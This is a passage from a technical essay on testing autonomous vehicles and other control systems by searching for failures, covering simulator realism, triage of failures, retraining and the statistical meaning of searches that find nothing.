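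This greatly enlarges the set of disturbances a failure search can use. A search that could vary only the movements of other cars can now also vary weather, light and unfamiliar objects, and complete driving software can react to the images. But a description such as "an elephant on the road" has no probability attached, so a search over such scenes can only be falsification unless someone supplies a disturbance model.

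Realism is also hardest to check for rare events, where the model is most useful. For example, nobody has a lidar recording of a Waymo car meeting a tornado to compare with the simulated one. Waymo writes that simulations converted from real dashcam videos are the most realistic. Its announcement includes no measurements of realism or of how often a failure in the world model also occurs on a track.

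### What Waymo publishes about its testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of directed testing at Waymo. It describes a library of scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the automated car has to react urgently. The scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. Most of the simulations used sensor data recorded on a test track, so the perception software had to deal with realistic noise.

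Because some crashes are unavoidable, Kusano and colleagues run each scenario with a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the conflict, and require the automated system to do at least as well across each group of similar scenarios. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, replacing the driver who had to react with this model prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk. The standard is demanding because no real driver is always attentive, and because the model is scored on the best of three responses (braking only, swerving left or swerving right), while a person has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

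The scenarios have no probabilities, and Kusano and colleagues say the program does not aim to estimate a crash rate. The tests also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. A good result means the system matches a careful driver on the collected scenarios, and the strength of that evidence depends on how complete the collection is.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, a more elaborate model driver developed with Delft University of Technology. According to Waymo (2026), ReD updates its predictions of what other road users will do, chooses between braking and swerving, and can slow down early to avoid a conflict. It needs no human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios, including scenarios generated by a search.

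Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Critic, an AI system that stress-tests the driving software and looks for subtle failures in its driving records. By August 2026, according to a later Waymo post, the Critic was examining millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. Neither post gives the search algorithm, the number of failures found or a failure rate, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search is.

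Waymo says that its driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model, though it also says that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". If that model has never learned how people behave around a flooded underpass, for example, the car may drive badly there, the simulator may show the scene wrongly, and the Critic may not detect either problem. Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation can replace driving without a human in the car, which reveals situations that simulations might miss.

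## Sorting and using the failures found

A search returns a list of failing paths, and engineers must decide which require a change to the system. Some failures do not recur when the engineers repeat the run. Others come from a flaw in the simulator, need disturbances that would almost never occur, or are impossible for the system to avoid. The remaining failures often share a few causes.

### Failures that do not recur

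The easiest check is to run the same input again. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Estimates of how many driving simulation tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1 to 5 percent of its tests flaky and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel among the causes.

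Discarding flaky tests is safe only if the randomness comes from the simulator. If it comes from the system under test, an occasional failure is real, and the share of repeats that fail is worth reporting. In the Apollo track tests, the car hit the pedestrian dummy in one of four runs of the same test, and two of the other runs were safe. Discarding every test with mixed results would have removed this one.

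A failure can also recur every time and still be a product of the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems and counted a failure as valid only if it appeared in all three of their simulators. When they searched with one simulator, 47 percent of the failures were valid on average. Their method, which runs each test in two simulators and favors tests on which the two agree, raised the share to 70 percent. With the same pair of simulators, however, the share was 99 percent for one lane-keeping system and 25 percent for another.

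The second simulator mainly reduced the work of separating valid failures from invalid ones. For one system, a search in a single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, but it also found many invalid ones. Agreement between simulators is imperfect evidence that a failure is valid. Two of the three simulators use the same game engine and all three showed sunny weather, so they may share errors. If only one simulator models the physics behind a real failure, requiring agreement rejects that failure.

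### The disturbances a failure needs

A failing path contains many disturbances, but usually only a few are needed to cause the failure. Delta debugging looks for those few by removing parts of the input, rerunning the test, and keeping each removal after which the system still fails. If the test is flaky, a run can pass by chance and make an irrelevant disturbance look essential.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, described a whole class of failures at once by searching for an STL formula about the disturbances such that paths satisfying it end in failure. Their genetic programming algorithm starts with 1,000 random formulas and improves them over 30 generations by keeping good ones, swapping pieces between them and replacing pieces at random. To score a formula, the algorithm draws paths that satisfy it from the disturbance model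 and averages their likelihoods, counting safe paths as zero.

In one test, a car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In each 0.18-second step, the oncoming driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976. Each abrupt action, such as accelerating hard or switching the turn signal, has probability 0.001. For one starting position, the best formula was that the oncoming car accelerates hard in the first two steps, and 97 percent of the paths that satisfied it ended in a collision. For another, the best formula was that the oncoming driver signals a turn in the first step but goes straight, and 99 percent of the paths that satisfied it ended in a collision.

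Such a formula gives a probability for the whole class rather than for a single path. Under the model, the probability of two hard accelerations in a row is 0.001², or one in a million, and that of the false signal is one in a thousand. Because nearly all of these paths fail, the two figures are approximate lower bounds on the probability of failure from the paths' starting positions. The figure for the accelerations is probably too low, because the model treats the steps as independent.

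The formulas were less informative for continuous disturbances. For a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the method returned exact accelerations of 0.019 and −0.026 meters per second squared, held throughout the run. Every path that satisfied this formula led to a failure, but the formula describes essentially one way of walking, so a designer cannot tell from it how differently a pedestrian could walk and still be hit. Corso and Kochenderfer also report at least ten times as many failures per run as importance sampling, but this comparison does not count the simulations needed to score the formulas.

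### Whether the system could have avoided the crash

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) classifies a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before the collision, the car had at least 5 meters of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 meters, where v is the speed in meters per second.

The rule can misclassify both avoidable and unavoidable crashes. Suppose a car drives at a constant 30 meters per second into a stationary truck, with no room to steer around it. Two seconds before impact, the car is 60 meters away and needs 71 meters to stop, so the rule classifies the crash as unavoidable, even if the truck had been visible for ten seconds. If a pedestrian instead steps out one second before impact, the rule classifies the crash as avoidable because the road was clear until then, even though the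 car had no reason to brake earlier. *Teach-to-Crash* itself describes the result as weak evidence that a failure is correctable.

*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) looks for a safe path the car could have taken. It reports that an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90 percent of the generated crashes by acting about two seconds before impact. An ideal system is a demanding standard, like the always-attentive driver in Waymo's tests.

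Another approach is to ask who was at fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, built a blame rule into the AST reward. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions occur if everyone follows them. For a car moving at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, the safe distance under RSS is

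v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2c), or zero if this is negative.

Here ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is how hard it must brake afterwards, and c is the hardest the front car can brake. A similar formula applies to the sideways gap. A situation is dangerous when the gap is too small both lengthwise and sideways, and a car behaves improperly if it then fails to make the required response.

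The distance a car needs depends heavily on ρ. With the other values that Corso and colleagues used, a car approaching a stationary object at 25 miles per hour needs 9.1 meters if ρ is zero and 15.6 meters if ρ is half a second. They set ρ to zero because their simulated car had no delay.

The changed reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car behaved improperly in more than a set share of time steps. If a run does not meet this condition, its penalty depends on the share of time steps with improper behavior instead of the miss distance. Corso and colleagues tested this on a car and one pedestrian at a crosswalk, drawing 1,000 runs from each trained search. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. In one, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the changed reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in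 most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run.

In their example of a collision that was the car's fault, sensor noise kept the car from stopping. The blame rule does not check whether that much noise is plausible, so an engineer has to check it separately. The rule can also exclude useful failures. The oncoming driver with the false turn signal is at fault, but people do forget to switch their signals off, and a designer may want the car to wait until the other car actually turns.

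### Grouping failures by cause

Corso and colleagues also addressed AST's tendency to return one kind of failure many times. They gave each failure a bonus proportional to its average distance from the failures already found. They measured the distance between two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between matching segments. The test had two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures.

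| Type of failure | Standard reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Front car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two weaknesses of the driving policy that the standard search had missed in the same number of iterations. The study did not test the bonus together with the blame rule, which might have removed the remaining 15.

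The distance between two failures' paths is only a rough guide to whether they share a cause. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the records of their track tests, the two unsafe runs of one test appeared to have different causes. Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second in one run, and kept switching between yielding and overtaking in the other. Any method that groups failures by their inputs would put these two together.

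In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) group runs with a decision tree and apply the method to simulated near mid-air collisions from the development of ACAS X. Each split in the tree tests a temporal-logic condition, such as whether the pilot was at some point responding to an active advisory. The results along a path through the tree describe the group at its end, and a program can translate that description into English.

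The algorithm learns from labeled runs and favors short questions that separate the labels well. For each of the two groups a question creates, it computes an impurity, which is 0 if all labels agree and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. The printed formula adds the two impurities without regard to group size, which can favor poor questions. With 50 runs of each label, splitting off a single run gives a total of 0.50, while a question that sends 80 percent of the runs with one label to one group and 80 percent of those with the other label to the other group gives 0.64, a worse score. Weighting each group's impurity by the group's size would correct this.

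A group of failures, or a formula that describes them, suggests a cause, which an experiment can confirm. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there. TaxiNet met this requirement in 55 percent of about 4,000 random runs.

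Plots of the score against each condition showed failures in the early morning and near a runway intersection. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared. They then retested failing cases, giving the steering controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every case they retested passed, so the fault lay in the network.

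### Retraining on the failures

The researchers retrained TaxiNet on new sets of images, each as large as the original set.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images, and concentrating on known failures added little. The last version was better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers trained the 82 percent version further, with 20 percent more images. Random images raised its success rate to 85 percent, but images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73 percent.

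In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) made falsification part of training from the start. They trained a simulated ship to reach a goal while giving way to another ship as the international collision regulations require. In each round, a search generated 16 new scenarios, running up to 320 simulations for each to find movements of the other ship that would make the learner break a rule. The learner then trained on scenarios drawn from the latest 1,024. The other ship also had to obey the rules, so the search could not cause violations by making it break them.

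To avoid vacuous passes, the search first looked for an encounter in which the learner had to give way, and only then for a wrong response. Müller and colleagues compared three search algorithms with ordinary training on random scenarios. The table gives results on 10,000 random test scenarios that the search had not produced, averaged over ten training runs.

| Share of scenarios | Ordinary training | With falsification |
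|---|---|---|
| Rules followed, among scenarios where the learner had to give way | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Learner had to give way | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| No violation, among all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Goal reached | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

When a rule applied, the ships trained with falsification broke it about half as often. But they also got into more situations where a rule applied, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3 percent to between 3.4 and 3.7 percent. That drop is no larger than the typical variation between training runs, about 1 percentage point. The ships also reached their goals much less often, partly because they made larger evasive maneuvers.

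Müller and colleagues also tested the ships on 10,000 adversarial scenarios. When a rule applied, ships with ordinary training followed it in 35.9 percent of cases, and ships trained with falsification followed it in at least 71.7 percent. The scenarios came from the pools used in training, though each ship had trained on only a small part of them. The searches that produced them had targeted earlier versions of the ships, so a new search against the finished ships, which the study does not report, could well find more violations.

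### Failures that move

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to repair a known weakness of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An attacker could beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the current attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

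The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker from a different starting point, using less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the program. The new attacker won 81 percent of games, again by capturing a ring, though one with a slightly different shape. If they had retested only with the old attackers, the repair would have looked almost complete.

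The comparison with vehicles is limited because an attacker in Go may play any legal move, however unusual, whereas the risk from a vehicle depends on how often the disturbances that cause failures occur. A repair that leaves only much rarer failures is therefore an improvement. To check whether a repair has achieved this, the tester has to estimate the failure probability again, using a proposal distribution fitted to the repaired system.

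Retesting a repaired system with the old proposal can miss all the remaining failures. For example, the one-dimensional system fails when its disturbance is above 4 or below −3.9. If engineers fix the failures above 4 and retest with the proposal centered at 4, they will almost certainly find no failures, although 60 percent of the original failure probability remains.

A retest should include random runs and a search algorithm that was not used in the repair. Replaying the old counterexamples is still useful for checking that the repair works, and differential testing of the old and new versions can reveal failures the repair introduced. Engineers also need scenarios kept out of both training and debugging. Each time they use the results on those scenarios to choose between versions, the scenarios become less independent, so the final version needs a fresh set.

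## What a search that finds nothing shows about risk

After a repair, engineers search again and hope to find no failures. A single counterexample would show that the system still violates the requirement, but passing runs can't prove that it never fails, no matter how many there are.

Most decisions depend on the weaker claim that the system fails rarely enough. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, distinguish this from the claim that no failure exists. No failure exists if the set of failing inputs is empty, whereas failures are rare if that set has low probability under the inputs the system meets in operation. In their example, an aircraft's terrain warning sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. The counterexample establishes the fault, but a certification authority also needs to know how often that combination occurs across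 the fleet. Ray and Thakkar point out that neither finding a counterexample nor failing to find one gives that rate.

### Zero failures in random runs

Independent random runs do put a bound on the rate. Suppose each of n runs fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all of them do pass, the tester can reject every value of p that would have made this outcome less than 5 percent likely. That leaves

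p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred straight passes therefore put an upper bound of about 1 percent on p. The 95 percent confidence level means that if p is above the bound, a tester would see n straight passes less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this system's p is below the bound. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. Ray and Thakkar calculate that showing p is at most one in a billion, at 95 percent confidence, takes about three billion runs without a failure.

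The best-known application is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, says that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US rate for human drivers at the time. That distance is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

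Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries, at least before the cars go on sale. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so the distance is now achievable. But the bound also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes while defending the report's conclusion in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update violates this assumption. Miles driven by the old version count toward the new one only if the new one is at least as safe, which the test was supposed to show.

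Simulated runs are much cheaper than real-world ones. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a controller in simulation, tests it on random scenarios and uses any violations for further training. When a test finds no violation, the method certifies with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε. About ln(1/δ)/ε passing runs are enough, which gives the 3/n bound again when δ = 0.05.

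Curcio and colleagues also write that one of their controllers guarantees that a simulated humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state, but the certificate supports only the weaker claim that falls are rare. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 runs, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 330,000 runs in a row without a fall.

Repeating a test until the system passes weakens the bound. Suppose engineers test ten versions in turn, each slightly worse than the bound allows and each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. To keep the overall error at 5 percent, the engineers have to divide this among the rounds in advance. A similar problem arises when they watch an estimated failure rate and stop as soon as its confidence interval looks good enough. Ray and Thakkar avoid it with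 confidence sequences, which are slightly wider intervals that hold at every sample size at once.

### A correct bound on a false requirement

None of the 15,000 randomly drawn inputs violated AT1, the transmission's speed limit, so the bound on the share of inputs that fail is 3/15,000, or 0.02 percent. Full throttle for 20 seconds does violate AT1. This counterexample is consistent with the bound, because by the earlier estimate only about one input in 64 million fails.

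Neither figure measures risk on the road, because the test drew every throttle value independently and uniformly and so almost never held the pedal down for 20 seconds. Drivers who press the pedal to the floor tend to keep it there. If one trip in 10,000 includes 20 seconds of full throttle from a standstill, the car breaks the requirement at least once in 10,000 trips, thousands of times the rate implied by the uniform draws. The 3/n bound applies to real operation only if the runs are drawn from the disturbance model and that model is accurate.

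### Why the bound does not apply to a directed search

The derivation multiplied (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if every run has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened in earlier runs. A directed search breaks this condition because it chooses each input based on earlier scores instead of sampling from the disturbance model. In an extreme case, a search could get stuck and repeat one passing input 1,500 times on a deterministic simulator, and the tester would learn no more than from a single run.

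The number of runs can also greatly understate the evidence from a directed search. CRLFal needed about 31 runs to violate AT1, so 1,500 CRLFal runs that found nothing would be much stronger evidence against a failure of that kind than 1,500 random runs.

Importance sampling is an intermediate case, because its runs can be independent even though they come from a proposal distribution. If n such runs all pass, the failure rate under the proposal is at most 3/n. The tester multiplies this by the largest possible importance weight to get a bound on p. If the proposal is a mixture that takes a tenth of its draws from the disturbance model, no weight exceeds 10, so p is at most 30/n. The n/10 draws from the disturbance model would give the same bound by themselves, so the other, directed runs do not tighten it when nothing fails.

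Some search algorithms are proven to converge. Lee and colleagues note that a rapidly exploring random tree can reach any reachable point in the limit of infinitely many samples, and their own tree search has a similar guarantee. Uniform random testing also eventually hits any failing region that fills some part of the box, but for AT1, a 95 percent chance of a hit requires about 190 million runs, or six years at one run per second. A budget of 1,500 runs has a 0.002 percent chance. To draw conclusions from a finite budget, a tester needs to know how fast the search converges, which depends on the size and shape of the failing region, and these are unknown until the region is found.

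### Covering the input box

An empty set of runs can prove that no failure exists if the score cannot change too quickly between them. Take an input of ten numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that moving any one of them changes the score by at most 40 per unit of distance. The tester runs every combination of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Any other input is within 0.05 of one of these grid points on every axis, so its score differs from that grid point's by at most

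10 × 0.05 × 40 = 20.

If every run on the grid scores above 20, that proves no input in the box fails, so the conclusion has no confidence level.

The grid has 10¹⁰ points, however, so running them all at one per second would take more than 300 years. The method is practical only when there are few inputs. The F-16 ground-avoidance benchmark varies three inputs, so a grid with ten points per axis takes 1,000 runs. A tester can also save runs by spacing them widely where scores are high, because a run that scores 60 rules out failures over a larger neighborhood than one that scores 5.

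Establishing the limit on how fast the score can change is harder. With a black box, the tester sees only how the score differs between completed runs, and it may change faster somewhere between them. Software that makes discrete decisions can also make the score jump. In one of Stroeve's encounters, a normal pilot response and no response were both safe, but a slow response caused a near mid-air collision that nobody could have inferred from the two safe results.

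A tester who has the source code can use a proof to cover part of the input space and sampling to cover the rest. Suppose a solver proves that the program passes on all inputs outside a region with probability w. The tester then samples runs only from that region, and if all n runs pass, the bound on the total failure probability is 3w/n. For a target of one in a billion, this reduces the number of runs needed from three billion to three million if the region has probability one in a thousand, and to 3,000 if it has probability one in a million.

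Ray and Thakkar's tool DiSE combines proof and sampling in this way. Given an assumed distribution of inputs, it determined the failure rate exactly for 59 of 126 small C programs. Its interval was narrower than plain sampling's on 64 of the 126 programs and wider on the other 62. Programs that a solver can analyze are far simpler than driving software, and the ACAS X testers could not have used the method because they had only compiled code.

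### Part-X: dividing the box into safe and failing parts

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, ask what a tester may conclude when the budget runs out without a violation. They call the lack of any guarantee at that point a major obstacle to using falsification in certification. Their algorithm, Part-X, replaces the known limit on the score's slope with a statistical model:

1. Run some inputs in each part of the box, starting with the whole box as one part, and fit a Gaussian process to the scores there.
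2. Use the model to estimate how low and how high the score could plausibly go within the part.
3. If even the low estimate is above zero, label the part safe. If even the high estimate is below zero, label it failing. Otherwise cut the part in two and return to step 1.
4. Keep sending some runs to the labeled parts, and withdraw a label if new scores contradict it.

The result is a map of the box and an estimate of the share of it that fails. The tester sets a tolerated error, and the guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that the failing volume inside the "safe" parts stays below it. That limit is a product with at least one factor for every part the algorithm has labeled:

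1 − [ln(1/u) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n

Here n is the number of runs in the part, α is a chosen significance level, and u is a probability that comes from the part's model. With α = 0.05 and u = 1, its most favorable value, a part with 100 runs contributes a factor of 0.87. With ten such parts, the guaranteed probability is at most 24 percent. With 1,000 runs in each part, it is at most 84 percent, but that would take 10,000 runs, and Pedrielli and colleagues gave each search 5,000 for the whole box.

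The guarantee also assumes that the system is deterministic, the score is smooth within each part, the first runs produce a model that passes cross-validation, and the parameters describing how quickly the score varies are known. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate these parameters from the same runs. A narrow dip in the score between the sampled points would violate the assumptions without showing up in the data.

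In the ARCH-COMP competition, several tools search the same benchmarks, so when one finds nothing, its result can be checked against the others. Khandait and colleagues print 95 percent confidence bounds from Part-X, the only tool that supplied any, but decline to analyze them in depth. The table gives a selection from 2026.

| Requirement and inputs | Part-X found a violation | Part-X's bounds on the failing share | Another method's successes |
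|---|---|---|---|
| AT2, arbitrary inputs | 10 of 10 | 9% to 18% | random testing, 10 of 10 |
| AT1, arbitrary inputs | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.07% | random testing, 0 of 10 |
| AT5, second gear, fixed steps | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random testing, 10 of 10 |
| AT5, first gear, arbitrary inputs | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | ATheNA, 5 of 10 |
| Five cars, CC4, fixed steps | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | ForeSee, 8 of 10 |

The first two rows are plausible. Random testing needed about eight runs to violate AT2, which suggests that about 13 percent of inputs fail. The third row cannot be right, because its upper bound is zero and Part-X found violations of the second-gear requirement in every attempt. Random testing also found violations in every attempt, after 74 runs on average, so more than 1 percent of inputs must fail.

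Nine of the upper bounds in the full results are zero. In three of these cases Part-X had found violations, and in the other six another tool found one in the 2025 or 2026 competition. A few of these bounds may still hold for the signal shapes that Part-X searched. With fixed steps, for example, it estimated the failing share for first gear at 22 to 59 percent. But when tools search the same box, a counterexample conflicts with a zero bound, because inputs very close to a counterexample normally fail too.

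The likely cause is that Pedrielli and colleagues calculate Part-X's bounds from the spread of estimates over repeated searches. If every search gives an estimated failing share of zero, the spread and the upper bound are also zero. As with importance sampling, agreement between repetitions cannot reveal an error they all share, so a bound of zero from this method is not evidence of safety.

### Conformal bounds on a surrogate

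In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) make no assumption about how smooth the score is. They draw inputs independently from the disturbance model, run them all and split the results in half. They use one half to fit a surrogate that predicts the score, and the other to measure how far each prediction is from the real score.

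Suppose the tester has 50 check runs and wants a bound that holds with probability at least 95 percent. The method takes the 49th smallest of the 50 errors, d. A new random input's score then falls within d of its prediction with at least that probability, because its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the other 50. If the surrogate's lowest prediction anywhere in a region is above d, a random input from that region passes with probability at least 95 percent. Otherwise, the method splits the region and tries again with fresh runs.

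The method's main attraction is that a poor surrogate makes d larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. With c check runs, the ranking argument supports a probability of at most c/(c + 1). A guarantee of 95 percent therefore needs at least 19 check runs, and bounding the failure probability at one in a billion needs about a billion, so conformal bounds don't avoid the large number of runs that random testing requires. Fan and colleagues overstate the method when they write that it can potentially provide the required guarantee with any number of runs.

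One of their examples shows the limit. They simulated a diabetic patient who eats five meals a day and required blood glucose to stay below a threshold. With ten runs per region, the method labeled the whole space of meal times and sizes safe at 95 percent, but 6.6 percent of that space was unsafe in their reference data. If they split the ten runs in half as the algorithm prescribes, they had five check runs, and the formula requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. Five check runs can support at most 83 percent, and an unsafe share of 6.6 percent is consistent with that.

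Even with enough samples, "safe at 95 percent" allows one input in twenty to fail. The 95 percent is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, so a particular surrogate can do worse. Splitting also adds bias, because a region is more likely to be labeled "safe" if its check runs happened to show small errors. The method requires independent draws, so a tester cannot apply it afterward to runs from a directed search.

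### Planting faults to measure the search

A tester can also measure how good the search is by planting known faults in copies of the system and counting how many the search catches. Suppose it catches 80 percent, and the tester initially gave the real system a 50 percent chance of containing a fault. Of 100 such systems, 50 would have a fault, and the search would miss it in 10 of them. The search would also find nothing in the 50 systems without a fault. So when the search finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 50 percent to 10 in 60, or about 17 percent.

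The probability of a fault after an empty search depends heavily on the probability before it. If 90 of the 100 systems had a fault, the search would miss 18 of them, and 18 of the 28 systems with empty results, or 64 percent, would have a fault. It is therefore better to report the factor by which an empty search multiplies the odds of a fault, here 0.2, and let readers apply it to their own starting odds. The catch rate is also uncertain. If the tester planted only ten faults and the search caught eight, the true rate could be as low as 44 percent, in which case an empty search would lower a 50 percent probability of a fault only to 36 percent.

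How often a search finds a fault also depends on the fault's size. Pedrielli and colleagues in effect varied this size in the F-16 benchmark by changing the starting altitude, because more of the aircraft's initial attitudes end in a crash when it starts lower. They ran Part-X 50 times at each altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per search.

| Starting altitude | Failing share, from random runs | Searches that found a crash | Probability of a fault after one empty search, starting from 50% |
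|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 feet | 680 per million | 50 of 50 | close to 0 |
| 2,338.0 feet | 2.3 per million | 35 of 50 | 23% |
| 2,338.2 feet | 0.8 per million | 23 of 50 | 35% |
| 2,338.4 feet | no failures found | 4 of 50 | 48% |

In the last row, 46 of the 50 searches found nothing although a failure exists. Finding nothing there is almost no evidence that failures are absent, while at 2,300 feet it would be very strong evidence. A tester who planted only faults as large as the one at 2,300 feet would report a catch rate of 100 percent without knowing how well the search finds smaller ones.

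Nobody found a crash at 2,338.5 feet or above. The lowest score rises by one foot for every extra foot of altitude, which suggests that the failures do disappear at about that height. But Part-X's estimate of the failing share barely changes, from 3.3 per million at 2,338.4 feet to 3.1 per million at 2,338.5, and both confidence intervals include zero. Pedrielli and colleagues reasonably call such results inconclusive.

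#### Repeating an empty search

Whether repeating a search helps depends on why it misses faults. At 2,338.0 feet, each search had a 70 percent chance of finding the same fault. Three empty searches would then be strong evidence that no such fault exists, because all three would miss a fault of that size only 2.7 percent of the time. But a catch rate of 80 percent can also mean that the search always finds four faults out of five and never finds the fifth, so a second empty search adds no evidence. A tester can distinguish these cases by running the search several times on each planted fault. Only a different method can find the faults that the search misses every time.

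#### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

People who plant faults to test a search choose ones they can think of, such as a wrong sign, a wrong threshold or a delayed message. Many of these cause failures over a large part of the input space, so ordinary testing would have caught them. Real faults that remain late in development have already escaped earlier tests, so they are probably harder to find. The catch rate measured on planted faults is therefore probably higher than the rate for real ones.

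Faults from the system's own history are more realistic than planted ones, but they too are biased toward faults that people can find, because somebody found each of them. Some real faults also have no planted equivalent. For example, the conflicting messages among three aircraft in the ACAS X tests came from a design that coordinates aircraft in pairs, and no one would produce that problem by altering a line of code.

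The tester can reduce the bias by having someone else plant the faults, choosing the search settings before seeing the faults, and including faults with very small failing regions. The tester can relate the results to risk by also estimating how probable each planted failure is under the disturbance model. For example, the search might find nearly all planted failures with a probability above one in 100,000 but few with a probability below one in a million. A search that finds nothing would then be evidence against common failures of these types, but not against rare ones.

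### What every bound takes for granted

Each of these conclusions concerns a particular version of the system, a written requirement, a range of allowed inputs and a simulator. Those that give a probability also depend on the distribution of inputs. Ray and Thakkar state that their guarantee holds only if that distribution is known exactly, and that a tester who estimates it from data must add the uncertainty of the estimate.

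Past a certain point, this uncertainty outweighs anything that more runs can contribute. Suppose three billion runs without a failure bound p at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the disturbance model or the simulator is badly wrong, in which case the real failure probability is one in 10,000. That possibility alone contributes

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, a thousand times the bound. Another three billion runs in the same simulator would not reduce it. Time spent on comparing the simulator with real tests would.

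### Whether to count an empty search as evidence

The argument for counting an empty search as evidence of safety is that a good search can find failures that random testing would probably miss. At 2,338.0 feet, Part-X found the F-16 crash in 70 percent of its searches, while 5,000 random runs would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If a search with that record finds nothing in a new version of the same system, the best explanation may well be that the fault is gone. Scientists reason in the same way when a theory passes a test that would probably have refuted it if it were false. Ignoring the result would mean treating a system that has passed several capable searches like an untested one. There is also no better alternative for very rare failures, since random testing can't check for failure rates of one in a billion either when each run takes a second.

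However, nobody can measure the chance that a search misses the faults actually present, which is the figure that matters, because every catch rate comes from faults that someone already knew about. Several methods can also miss the same failure, as happened with the steam condenser. Incentives are another problem, because a weak search tends to find nothing. A developer who wants an empty result can choose a small budget, a narrow range of inputs or an unsuitable algorithm. Counterexamples avoid this problem because replaying one confirms the failure, regardless of who found it or why.

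The tester can answer the objection about incentives by fixing the methods, ranges and budget in advance, and by publishing the search's catch rates on faults that someone else planted. These steps don't answer the objection about unknown faults, which therefore limits what the result can support. When a search finds nothing, it is reasonable to lower the estimated odds of faults similar to those it has been shown to catch, and to leave the odds of other faults nearly unchanged.

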